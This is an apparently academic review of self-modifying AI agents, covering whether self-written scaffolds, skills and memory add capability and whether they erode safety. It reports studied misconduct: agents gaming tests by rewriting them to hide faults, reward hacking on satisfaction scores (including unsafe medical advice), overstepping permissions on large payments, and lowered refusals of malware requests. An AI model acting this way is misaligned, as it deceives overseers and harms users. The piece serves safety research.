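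Ren and colleagues distinguish saved skills that act on the task, as the clock tool does, from those that act on the agent's own configuration, for example by rewriting its prompt or reorganizing its memory. Any layer for tools would need this distinction. An agent that improves a skill of the second kind is improving the means by which it changes itself, yet the two kinds can look alike in a folder of scripts.

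### Whether this is just learning

A sceptic can accept every layer and still doubt that self-modification is a separate problem. A commenter on *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code*, a forum post calling for experiments on self-modifying software, argued that the challenges of safe self-modification are not very different from those of safe learning. Learning also changes an agent and raises the same worry about whether the agent's goals will stay stable. The commenter added that an AI system can hardly do without learning, while developers could probably switch off deeper self-modification if they had to.

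Much of this is right about the billing agent. A new employee who came to believe that the date test was unreliable would also stop investigating it, and nobody would call that self-modification. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) likewise treats an agent's memory as learning during use that outlasts a session, but Herd sees this as a reason to worry more about memory. He argues that agents that remember will acquire new beliefs and habits, so their effective alignment may shift, and that companies will build them anyway because they are more useful.

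A reply to the sceptic has to identify something that ordinary learning lacks. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, propose the agent's ability to change how it will respond to later correction. They concede that ordinary neural networks can also lose the capacity to learn, but argue that a self-modifying agent can cause this loss itself, can have an incentive to do so, and can compound it with each further edit. They imagine a learner with two sources of feedback, task reward and human correction, that gradually reduces the weight it gives to correction. It keeps getting better at its task while each correction has less effect on it.

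The billing agent's note doesn't do this. If the owner tells the agent that customers are complaining about dates, the agent can still rewrite the note. An instruction to ignore complaints about time zones would be different, and so would control code that dropped the owner's messages before the model saw them. The owner could still fix either problem by deleting the instruction or code, since a frozen model can't have lost its capacity to respond. But the owner would have to find it first, and could no longer correct the agent in the usual way, by telling it what was wrong.

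The sceptic is therefore mostly right about notes and task tools, but less so about edits to the mechanisms through which an agent learns and takes orders. This distinction also makes the commenter's switch more useful than it sounds, because a company that couldn't do without its agent's memory could still make the control code and the rules for handling corrections read-only.

### The four views applied to six cases

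In the sixth case in the table, a fine-tuning job, an agent gathers training data from its own work and starts a run that adjusts its model's weights. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that both rewrites its scaffold and trains its weights. Ren and colleagues call changes to the weights the indirect form of self-improvement, because the agent supplies the experience and a separate training procedure makes the change.

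| Case | The scaffold is part of the agent | Only weights count | The agent builds a niche | Self-modification comes in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad within one session | No, because it doesn't outlast the task | No | No, because later sessions don't inherit it | Close to none |
| Saved note | Yes, if the agent wrote it and relies on it | No, it is new input | It changes the surroundings, but nothing is selected | Memory layer, load 0.61 |
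| Edited instructions | Yes | No, it is new input | It changes the surroundings of every agent that loads the file | Self-description layer, load 0.02, or more if it spreads to memory |
| Reusable tool | Yes, if it takes over steps the agent would otherwise reason through | No, it is equipment | Yes, if it changes which later tools or repairs survive | No layer; depends on what the tool lets the agent reach |
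| Edited control code | Yes | No, though the model no longer decides everything | Yes, on the same condition as for a tool | No layer; probably high, since it affects all the others |
| Fine-tuning job the agent starts | Yes, if the agent then runs on the new weights | Yes, on the same condition | The agent's output shapes a later model | Runtime weight layer, load 0.90 |

The views barely differ on the scratchpad, and under most of them fine-tuning counts as self-modification. They differ more on the four edits in between. That disagreement is partly about what words mean, which no experiment will settle, and partly about facts.

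One question is whether a self-built scaffold lets an agent do things that the same model couldn't do without it. If it adds little, calling the files equipment does no harm. Another question is whether an agent's edits can make its behaviour less safe while its weights stay fixed, and if so, whether deleting the offending file is enough to undo the change. Someone who counts only weights would expect deletion to work, while someone who accepts the ratchet argument would expect part of the change to survive in whatever the owner overlooked. The niche view depends on whether early edits affect which later ones the agent keeps. A scale of degrees is useful only if an edit's place on it predicts something, such as how long the edit's effects last or how often developers' existing tests miss it.

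## Whether a self-built scaffold adds capability

The billing agent's clock tool saves time, but it doesn't make the agent better at repairing date code. Some agents have solved tasks they used to fail after rewriting their scaffolds, while others have done worse after writing themselves instructions.

### Elicitation and acquisition

A scaffold can raise an agent's score in two ways. The first is elicitation, which uses prompts, tools or extra computation to draw out what the model can already do. For example, a model that can work out how to fix a bug may still fail if its only editing tool overwrites whole files, and a tool that changes one line at a time may let it succeed. The second is acquisition, in which the scaffold stores something the agent learned by working, such as the billing agent's note about UTC.

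The weights limit both. The ceiling that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe applies to every scaffold a model could build, whatever the scaffold contains. The difference between elicitation and acquisition is where the useful information came from, and timing offers a way to test it. Suppose somebody asks the same writer for a scaffold twice, once before it has attempted any task and once afterwards. If $S(\theta,\Sigma)$ is the share of tasks that a deployed pair solves and $\Sigma_0$ is the scaffold it started with, then

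$$S(\theta,\Sigma_{\text{after}})-S(\theta,\Sigma_0)=\big[S(\theta,\Sigma_{\text{before}})-S(\theta,\Sigma_0)\big]+\big[S(\theta,\Sigma_{\text{after}})-S(\theta,\Sigma_{\text{before}})\big]$$

The first bracket can only be elicitation, because the writer had only its training and a description of the tasks to draw on. The second is evidence of acquisition if two more ordinary explanations can be ruled out: the agent may have used more computation the second time, or its files may contain answers to the test tasks. None of the studies below was designed to measure this split, but several come close to measuring one of the brackets.

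### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine had to prove that a rewrite was worthwhile before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands, and a tool that views or overwrites entire files. It then repeats a loop:

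1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own Python code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest children attempt 200 in all.
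5. Any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set, so the best agent was probably somewhat overfitted to those 50 tasks. The SWE-bench score may also be slightly inflated, because it too comes from tasks used in the search.

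The useful edits were fairly ordinary. The agent learned to view a file by line numbers and replace a single passage of text. It also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed no new facts to think of these features, which suggests that the edits elicited capability it already had. But nobody could have predicted which features would help. Zhang and colleagues point out that a testing tool that suits one set-up can confuse an agent in another. The agent therefore did gain knowledge from the two weeks of trials. It learned what works for this model on these tasks, and so how to elicit more from its own weights.

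Two comparisons suggest that the gains depend on how the loop is set up. In one, the original agent did all the rewriting, so its improved descendants never edited any agent's code, and the gains soon tapered off. This is the better evidence for *self*-modification, because it suggests that becoming a better programmer also made the agent better at improving itself. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, and a single bad rewrite held back everything that followed. The researchers set the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents never edited them.

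### The systems that followed

This 2025 result used a model that is now old. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026 a small open model with 9 billion weights had scored 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified in a minimal scaffold. That is more than twice the score of the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent, so a better scaffold now has less room to raise the score on this benchmark.

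Qiu, Seneviratne and colleagues (2026) review later work in *HarnessNet*. In MOSS, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent revises its own software. Meta-Harness searches over complete scaffolds, using their source code, logs and scores. Self-Harness looks for the weaknesses of a particular model and tests proposed fixes. Other systems keep adapting the scaffold as the incoming tasks change.

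Qiu and colleagues also describe what is now the usual arrangement, in which a separate coding agent reads the first agent's logs and edits its scaffold. Such a scaffold isn't self-built by the conditions that Ren and colleagues set, because the agent that benefits from the edits didn't write them. Results from these systems show how much a rewritten scaffold can add, but are weaker evidence of how well agents rewrite their own.

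### Skills written before any attempt

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested the agents' own writing directly. Their benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, natural science and software, and a program checks each result. Three agents worked without skills, with skills they had written themselves, and with skills that human experts had curated. The table shows the percentage of tasks they passed:

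| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Curated skills added 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points. Self-written skills left the agents 8.1 to 11.5 points *below* where they had been with none.

The experiment's design explains much of this. In a first session, the agent saw the task but had instructions to write skills for tasks of that type rather than solve it. A fresh session then received the task and the skills. The agent that wrote the skills never found out whether they worked, so the experiment measures the first bracket, which was negative.

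To find out why, Li and colleagues read a small number of logs, mostly from tasks where the gap was extreme. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs they examined, the agent never mentioned the skills. When an agent did use its skills, a mistake in them could carry through to the answer. One skill file listed the coordinates in a 3D scan as being in millimetres and included a thousandfold conversion, and the solver ran the script without questioning it. (The checker for that task later changed to accept the millimetre reading too, so some of those failures were due to the benchmark.) In another case, the first session produced a correct 3D file while exploring, left it in a temporary folder as instructed, and used up the run writing the skill. In the clearest success, the skill was close to an answer key, because the agent had written down the exact page elements that the checker would inspect.

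These causes don't fully explain the numbers. An unopened skill should leave the score unchanged, not 11 points lower. The Claude Code runs with self-written skills also used a higher effort setting than the runs without skills. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size.

An earlier version of the benchmark reported a much smaller loss. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives it as 1.3 points, compared with a gain of 16.2 points for curated skills. Li's group has since revised the tasks, moved to newer models and built a new task format so that agents could write skills and solve tasks in isolated sessions. Because the set-ups differ, the larger loss doesn't mean that agents have become worse at writing skills.

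*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) found that self-written skills had almost no effect on performance in investment tasks such as building a portfolio. Again the agents wrote their skills before answering, this time within a single episode. Excluding one model that scored zero throughout, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with self-written skills and 0.528 with curated ones. Agents loaded their self-written skills in 97.7% of episodes, so the small gain wasn't due to agents ignoring them. They used about twice as many tokens as agents without skills to gain 0.005. The curated packages included tested programs for the calculations, which agents in the other two conditions lacked, so much of the advantage of curated skills may come from those programs.

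### Skills written after the attempt

In *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents first tried 75 of the SkillsBench tasks without skills. When an attempt produced usable material, the agent turned it into a skill, then tried the same task five more times with the skill installed. All the agents, including Claude Code, ran on GPT-5.5.

This time every agent that wrote its own skills improved. Codex rose from 44.8% to 47.5%, Claude Code from 42.4% to 44.3%, and MUSE-Autoskill, the researchers' own agent, from 47.0% to 53.4%. If a skill has tests, MUSE-Autoskill runs them before accepting the skill; otherwise it relies on weaker checks. It also keeps notes on how each skill performs, merges overlapping skills and removes those that keep failing, which may be why it gained the most.

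Both studies tested Codex with GPT-5.5. It lost 11 points when it wrote skills before trying the tasks and gained nearly 3 when it wrote them afterwards. The studies differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that the benefit of trying the tasks first is large enough to outweigh the loss from writing skills without that experience.

The averages also show which tasks the gain came from. MUSE-Autoskill produced skills for 47 of the 75 tasks. Without skills it had averaged 74.9% on those 47, and

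$$\frac{47 \times 74.9\%}{75} \approx 47.0\%$$

which is its entire score on all 75. It had therefore scored essentially nothing on the other 28, and it never got a skill for any of them. On the 47, its own skills raised its average to 85.2%, higher than the 81.2% it reached with skills written by people. But the same arithmetic shows that the human-written skills got it to about 24% on the 28 tasks where it had been getting zero. So the agent's own skills made it more reliable at things it could already do some of the time, while other people's skills let it do things it couldn't.

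In one task, the agent had to build a controller that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. It succeeded in two of five attempts without its skill and in all five with it. The skill contains the control equation and tuning advice, which GPT-5.5 could presumably have produced without it, and the file format that the checker requires. Knowing the file format is useful mainly for repeating the same task, as the agent did. The experiment can't show how much the skills would help with a new task.

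### Keeping and pruning

Adding to a scaffold can make an agent worse at tasks it could already do. Even the curated skills in SkillsBench lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases because a skill's elaborate procedure replaced a simpler one the model would have used on its own. Tasks that came with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10. The few tasks with the longest documentation gained less than a point.

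Pruning a skill library can improve an agent's performance as well as reduce cost. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) measured the benefits of keeping and managing a library separately. Its agents made 50 or 100 attempts at each of several machine-learning problems, recording lessons as they went. Keeping a library raised average performance by 2.1% compared with the same agent without one, and deleting any skill that the agent had not chosen for five attempts in a row raised it by another 4.1% (both are relative changes, not percentage points). With one of the models, deletion left 31 skills at the end of a run instead of 312.

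A different form of memory, the researchers' "folding" method, helped more. It keeps a short digest of every past attempt, which the agent can expand for details, instead of keeping only the most recent attempts in full. Folding beat the ordinary method by 8.6% on average. During the first tenth of a run, agents with and without folding set a new best score equally often, in about 35% of attempts. After that, agents with folding did so in 12.0% of attempts and the others in 10.2%. Acquisition should produce this pattern, with no advantage until the agent has some experience to draw on.

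These gains depend on rules that people wrote. The agents supplied the lessons and chose which to consult, but the researchers designed the folding and set the threshold for deletion. Each library also started empty on every new problem, so the study doesn't show that lessons from one problem help with the next. The stronger models also used their skills less. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b chose six or seven for each attempt, while GPT-6 Sol chose about one for every two attempts.

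Tam and colleagues then combined folding with deletion in a system called MLEvolver, running on GPT-6 Sol. It reached medal standard in 16 of 22 past public machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. Two rival research systems did so in 13 and 14 with the same model and number of attempts.

### Moving the scaffold to another model

If a gain is in the files, it should survive a change of model. Zhang and colleagues took the best scaffold from their SWE-bench run, which had evolved around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and put other models in it:

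| Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The files helped both models, but the newer Claude gained four times as much as its predecessor, though it had done no better in the starting scaffold. Its greater ability was already in the weights, but the crude editing tool had kept the model from using it, which makes this one of the clearest cases of elicitation in the literature.

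Qiu and colleagues' results point more towards acquisition. They linked four agents, all running on a small frozen model, Qwen3.5-9B, and tested them on household chores in a text-based simulation. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the scaffolds. The small model alone completed 12% of the test tasks. The four agents completed 17% with scaffolds that GPT-5.6 Sol had written from a description of the tasks, and about 70% after it had studied failures on separate training tasks and revised the scaffolds several times. Almost all of the gain came from these revisions, and stored answers can't explain it because the test tasks were new. In a single-agent version, the first-draft scaffold cut the success rate from about 57% to 22%, much as the untested skills did in SkillsBench.

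The revised scaffolds then worked with other models. Gemma 4, from a different family, completed 69% of the tasks, almost exactly what the original model had achieved. Ornith 1.5, a further-trained version of the original model, completed only 50%. Most of what the scaffolds had gained from the failures was in the files and did not depend on one set of weights. But the small agents did not write those files. A stronger model worked out how to address the small agents' failures.

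Tang and colleagues come closest to comparing the contributions of a deployed model and its scaffold. They trained a 9-billion-weight model to repair software, while a separate model, again GPT-5.6 Sol, developed new tools and automatic reminders for it. They then froze the weights and tested the agent with and without these additions. For a model trained only in the basic scaffold, the additions raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 52.2% to 54.2%, and scores on two other benchmarks by 5.3 and 2.3 points. For a model trained alongside the additions, the gains were 4.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.7 and 4.7 points on the others. Training with the additions made them about twice as useful on two of the three benchmarks and somewhat more useful on the third.

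Changes to the weights mattered more. Training had already raised the first model's score in the basic scaffold from 42.2% to 52.2%, a gain five times as large as the one the tools then added. The group trained each version only once, so the exact ratio is uncertain. They also gave the model written skills during training and removed them before testing. Most of the benefit remained because it was by then in the weights, whereas removing the tools lowered the score. Training can evidently move a lesson from a file into the weights, but an agent with a frozen model has no way to do this.

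### What the results mean for the four views

These results give some support to the view that only the weights count as the agent. The same files added 10 points or 40 depending on the weights, and MUSE-Autoskill's own skills never reached the tasks on which it had been scoring zero. But a scaffold can add too much to be dismissed as mere equipment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19% in the starting scaffold, and a test in that scaffold alone would have missed two-thirds of what the same weights could do in a better one.

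The view that the scaffold is part of the agent works better for assessment, since several of these scores make sense only for a model and scaffold together. It fits the transfer results less well. Otto's notebook would be of little use to a stranger, but Gemma 4 did almost as well with the scaffolds as the model whose failures had shaped them. Files that work equally well for any model are more like a textbook than a memory. The billing agent's note is closer to Otto's notebook, because it is useful only to an agent working on that company's code.

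The niche view would predict transfer, because an inherited environment affects whoever lives in it next. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, scaffolds also vary, leave descendants and compete, which doesn't happen in a series of sessions with a frozen model. Its best SWE-bench agent had ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, so some edits that lowered the score may have changed which later edits raised it. However, the benchmark never changed in response to the agents, so the system is a clearer example of evolution than of niche construction.

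The evidence gives less support to the view that self-modification comes in degrees, because the type of edit predicts capability poorly. Skills lowered Codex's score by 11 points in one study and raised it by nearly 3 in another. Capability seems to depend more on whether the agent had tried the task before writing the edit and whether anything tested what it wrote. Tallam's formula includes neither factor. The billing agent wrote its note after trying the task, but nothing tested the note.

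## Whether behaviour can become less safe while the weights stay fixed

After three rounds of saving lessons from its own work, a coding agent with frozen model weights solved 60% of a set of software tasks, up from 46%, but its refusal rate for requests to write malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report these results in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, where they tested what happens to safety when an agent changes its memory, tools, workflow (the control code that arranges calls to the model) or weights. They call unintended harmful change of this kind "misevolution".

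### Saved strategies and refusals

The coding agent, SE-Agent, ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. It worked through 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified three times and condensed its attempts into strategies. Shao and colleagues then loaded the strategies into its context window and gave it RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code. Refusals fell from 159 without the strategies to 87 with them, and successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 responses were presumably code too incomplete or irrelevant to count as a refusal or a successful attack.

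The strategies came from ordinary bug repairs, so the agent hadn't practised writing malware. The researchers suspect that agents rely on past successes without checking whether they fit the new request. But along with the memory, the researchers also added an instruction to the prompt telling the agent to use its past strategies to complete the task. They didn't test that instruction with an empty memory or with filler text of the same length, so this experiment alone can't show which change weakened the refusals.

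### Agents that copied whatever had earned good ratings

In a second memory experiment, agents gave advice or service in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The prompt defined success as a high satisfaction score, and the memory listed how often each action had earned one. In the customer-service example, refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explaining the policy 2%. When a customer asked what the exchange policy was, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's last order. In a medical example, when a user reported a gunshot wound to the chest, the same model recommended rest and steady breathing, citing the 1% success rate of sending people to the emergency room.

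Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, meaning the agent pursues the score instead of what the score is meant to measure. In one run, seven models did this at rates ranging from 14 of 40 cases (GPT-5) to 39 of 40 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). None of them did it without the memory. Human judges agreed with the judging model on all but one or two of each model's cases.

However, the researchers wrote these memories by hand and made them extremely lopsided, so the results show how a model behaves with a biased record but not how often an agent would build one itself. A smaller experiment let the record grow through 100 simulated customer conversations. The agent behaved well until round 60, then abruptly got worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The experiment used only one scenario with ten test questions. It is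 also unclear what feedback the agent received, because the evaluator prompt in the paper's appendix rewards a sales representative only for lying about a drone, which doesn't match the refund story.

### Reused tools and rearranged workflows

Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was ordinary, and the agent could write a reusable tool while doing it; the second was sensitive. In one pair, the agent wrote a tool for unpacking archives, then used it on an archive containing a file path that could cause files to be written outside the chosen folder. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that found names and phone numbers in customer records. It later used the tool to anonymize medical records, but the tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

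Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent applied a sound tool without a necessary check. This can happen without the model becoming less cautious, since a weakness in a saved tool recurs whenever the agent runs it. But the study has no comparison group of agents that wrote new code for the second task. Such agents might have made the same mistakes, in which case the tool library preserved a weakness the model already had.

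The same agents were poor at inspecting other people's code. Given 371 copies of public projects containing hidden malicious code, the most cautious of six models refused to package 7.3% of them. The prompt had told the models to rely mainly on each project's description. Adding a line that asked them to consider safety raised refusals to about 69% for two models, which means that much of the failure was inattention that a prompt could correct.

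For workflows, the researchers used AFlow, which searches for better ways to arrange calls to a model. Over 20 rounds, it developed a workflow for Qwen2.5-72B that scored higher on a coding benchmark. The final version had the model write three answers and choose among them. On RedCode-Gen, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. In the example the researchers examined, the selection step picked the most complete piece of malware.

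Simple arithmetic may explain most of the fall in refusals. If each of the three attempts refused independently with probability 0.363, and the selection step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did:

$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

That is close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the match may be partly luck. But the calculation shows how a workflow can become less safe while the model behaves as cautiously on each call as before.

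### The same test after retraining

Shao and colleagues also tested models that had trained themselves on coding problems of their own invention, a method called Absolute Zero. They ran RedCode-Gen on two of these models, which allows a rough comparison with agents whose weights stayed fixed:

| What changed | Model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: saved strategies | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% |
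| Memory: records of past attempts | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.3% | 11.9% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 32.5% | 5.0% |

Editing the scaffold led to drops of 31 to 45 percentage points, and retraining led to drops of about 28 to 31. The models and methods differ too much for this to show that memory is worse than retraining. Even the two rows for Qwen2.5-72B start ten points apart, which suggests how much the set-up matters. But the table is evidence against the assumption that only a change to the weights can seriously weaken a model's refusals.

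RedCode-Gen may also be unusually sensitive to declines in safety. On HarmBench, a broader set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses from four self-trained models fell by only 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The researchers didn't test the memory or workflow agents on HarmBench, where those agents' safety losses might also be smaller.

Safety declined gradually over 200 steps of self-training, whereas the customer-service agent's behaviour changed suddenly after one rewarded refund. If that pattern holds more widely, periodic tests would catch a decline caused by changes to the weights more easily than one caused by changes to memory.

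None of the fixes worked completely. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusals from 87 to 107 of the 160 requests. That recovered about 28% of the refusals it had lost and left its score on software tasks unchanged. A safety reminder in the workflow's selection step recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals. Extra safety training recovered 3.25 of the 4.5 points that one self-trained model had lost on HarmBench.

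Emptying SE-Agent's memory should restore all the safety the agent lost, but it would also remove the 14-point gain on software tasks. The company that owns the agent therefore has a reason to keep the memory and accept a partial fix.

### Content or length

Long inputs can make a model behave worse whatever they contain, so an experiment on memory needs a control for length. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, provided one. Their agents built up experience from harmless web tasks only, and then received harmful requests to carry out in a browser. In the control condition, the researchers removed the experience and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded:

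| Model | No experience | Longer instructions | Saved experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 38 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 17 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 49 | 64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 41 | 51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 68 | 79 |

Length accounts for at most 3 points of any of these increases. In a simulated household, saved experience again raised the success rate of harmful requests for all five models, by 2.6 to 8.9 points, while the longer instructions barely changed it or lowered it. The control doesn't separate the effect of the lessons in the memories from the effect of having any past experience at all. The experiment by Dabas and colleagues helps to separate them, since neutral memories had much less effect there.

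Zhao and colleagues then read cases in which saved experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved what they call execution bias. The memories recorded how to get things done, such as opening an object and placing something in it, but almost never a reason to stop. Giving the agents more of these harmless memories at a time made them even less safe.

In other cases the experience had only taught the agent the right output format, which let it finish a harmful task it would previously have failed. This was the main cause in up to 17% of the browser cases and between 18% and 39% of the household cases. Some of the measured loss of safety therefore came from the agent becoming better at harmful tasks it was already willing to do.

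Adding memories of refusals to the store held the rise in harmful behaviour down. It also made agents refuse harmless tasks more often.

### Newer models

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the rating and tool experiments on 11 newer models (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). The two teams share several researchers, and the 40 rating cases again used a designed list of experiences, so this is an update rather than an independent check.

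Ten of the 11 models again copied what had scored well. In customer service, the rate of their unsafe responses rose from 0% or 10% to between 90% and 100%. In sales, the same ten were already unsafe in 40% to 80% of cases without memory, so the memory explains only part of the problem there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% in every field, which shows that a model can be given a biased record and not follow it.

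Warnings in the prompt had inconsistent effects. They cut GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales from 100% to 0% but left its customer-service figure at 100%. Two other models gave more unsafe responses in sales when warned. Unsafe reuse of self-written tools ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. Liu and colleagues compare this with 0% before self-evolution, but their measure counts only harm from a stored tool, so an agent with no tool library can only score 0%.

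*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on late-2026 models, because the agents wrote their own notes. In one experiment, Claude models repaired outdated tests for correct code that they could not edit. Updating the test was the right repair, and the agents kept notes on how to do it. After ten such sessions, they faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the code was broken. In one, a permission check gave an unknown role administrator powers. The right response in these cases was to leave the test failing and report the fault.

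Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 3.2% of attempts without notes and 82.3% with them. A single earlier session raised the figure to 54.2%. The agents usually rewrote the test to expect the faulty result, so that anyone who later fixed the code would see the test fail. Something very similar may have gone wrong with the billing agent, whose clock tool makes the date test pass whether or not the invoices are right.

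When Sonnet 5 received the full transcripts of the ten sessions instead of its notes, it hid the fault in only 0.8% of attempts. The transcripts must have been much longer than the notes, so length can't explain the difference. The content of the notes seems to have mattered more than the events of the sessions.

Liang and colleagues describe the problem in terms of scope. Let $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the agent's experience $H$ justifies a lesson, and $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ the situations that its note $m$ covers. The note is too broad if

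$$\mathrm{sc}(m)\setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \varnothing$$

which means that it covers at least one situation the experience doesn't justify. The billing agent had seen a test pass in UTC, and wrote that the billing code was fine. An agent can also apply a well-worded note where it doesn't belong, so careful writing wouldn't solve the whole problem.

In another experiment, agents started with minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. In 93% of 599 notes, the agents recorded a broader permission than the user had given. The agents then faced simulated high-stakes tasks, including a payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account. Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of attempts and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Without notes, the rate was under 1%.

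These agents skipped checks they could have run themselves, even though the user had never told them to skip those checks. Their behaviour can be defended as doing what the user asked only on the tasks where safety depended on asking the user.

More capable models weren't consistently safer. ImpossibleBench contains software tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. With notes from the test repairs, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while the weaker Sonnet 4.6's rose by 4 points. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, rose only from 18% to 19%. But notes about users hurt by lax feedback led Fable 5 to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments. Without notes, no model did so in more than 4%.

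### Edits that made agents safer

Self-written changes can also improve safety. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own persona files. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often against all four models, though for two of them the difference was only one attack out of 30. The success rate fell most for Qwen3-32B, from 53% to 33%.

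The agents' reading probably explains this result, since 34 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook discussed safety awareness. The test covered only one rewritten file and one kind of attack, so it is weak evidence about persona edits in general. It fits the memory results, though, in which the direction of the change depended on what the agent saved.

### Which kinds of drift the evidence supports

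The evidence is strongest for memory. Several groups have found that notes or strategies from harmless work can make an agent refuse less, check less or hide faults while its weights stay fixed. The effect appears in coding, browser and household agents, and in models from 2024 to late 2026. Its size ranges from a few percentage points to nearly 80, and some models resist particular forms of it. All of these results come from simulations and test environments, often with tasks researchers designed to expose the problem, so nobody can yet estimate how common it is in ordinary use.

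For workflows, the one clear result comes from a single model that was already unsafe more than half the time. The tool experiments show that agents write and reuse vulnerable code, but not that keeping a tool library makes them less safe than writing new code each time. For persona files, the Moltbook result points towards more safety, and Tallam's experiment with a restored self-description suggests that an edit may keep affecting behaviour after it is removed.

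A supporter of the weights-only view can accept all of this and still call the notes input. But testing a model's refusals without its notes doesn't show how it will respond with them after a few weeks of deployment. Deleting the notes wouldn't repair a test that the agent had already rewritten, and further self-improvement can't be relied on to fix the remaining faults. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that faults introduced during self-improvement often persisted after the agents continued improving themselves on clean tasks.

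## Whether rules and tests aimed at models miss these changes

When the billing agent saves a note, none of the main AI laws requires the company running it to test the agent again. Most of these laws, and AI developers' own safety policies, focus on the trained model and place duties on the firm that trained it. But some also take the surrounding software into account, and one regulates whole systems.

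### Rules that count computing power

The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks, such as those behind coding agents. A firm that adapts somebody else's model needs to know whether it takes on those duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a rough test. The firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original:

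$$C_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{orig}}$$

For a model trained with $3\times10^{25}$ operations, the threshold is $10^{25}$ operations. Saving a note involves no training, so $C_{\text{mod}}$ stays at zero however many notes the agent writes.

The rule doesn't match the weights-only view either. A small fine-tuning job of $10^{21}$ operations changes the weights, so it can count as self-modification under most views, yet it is 10,000 times smaller than the threshold. The guidelines use compute to decide who is responsible for a model. For that purpose, using a third of the original training compute is a plausible sign that a firm has made something new, but compute is a poor measure of how much an agent's behaviour has changed.

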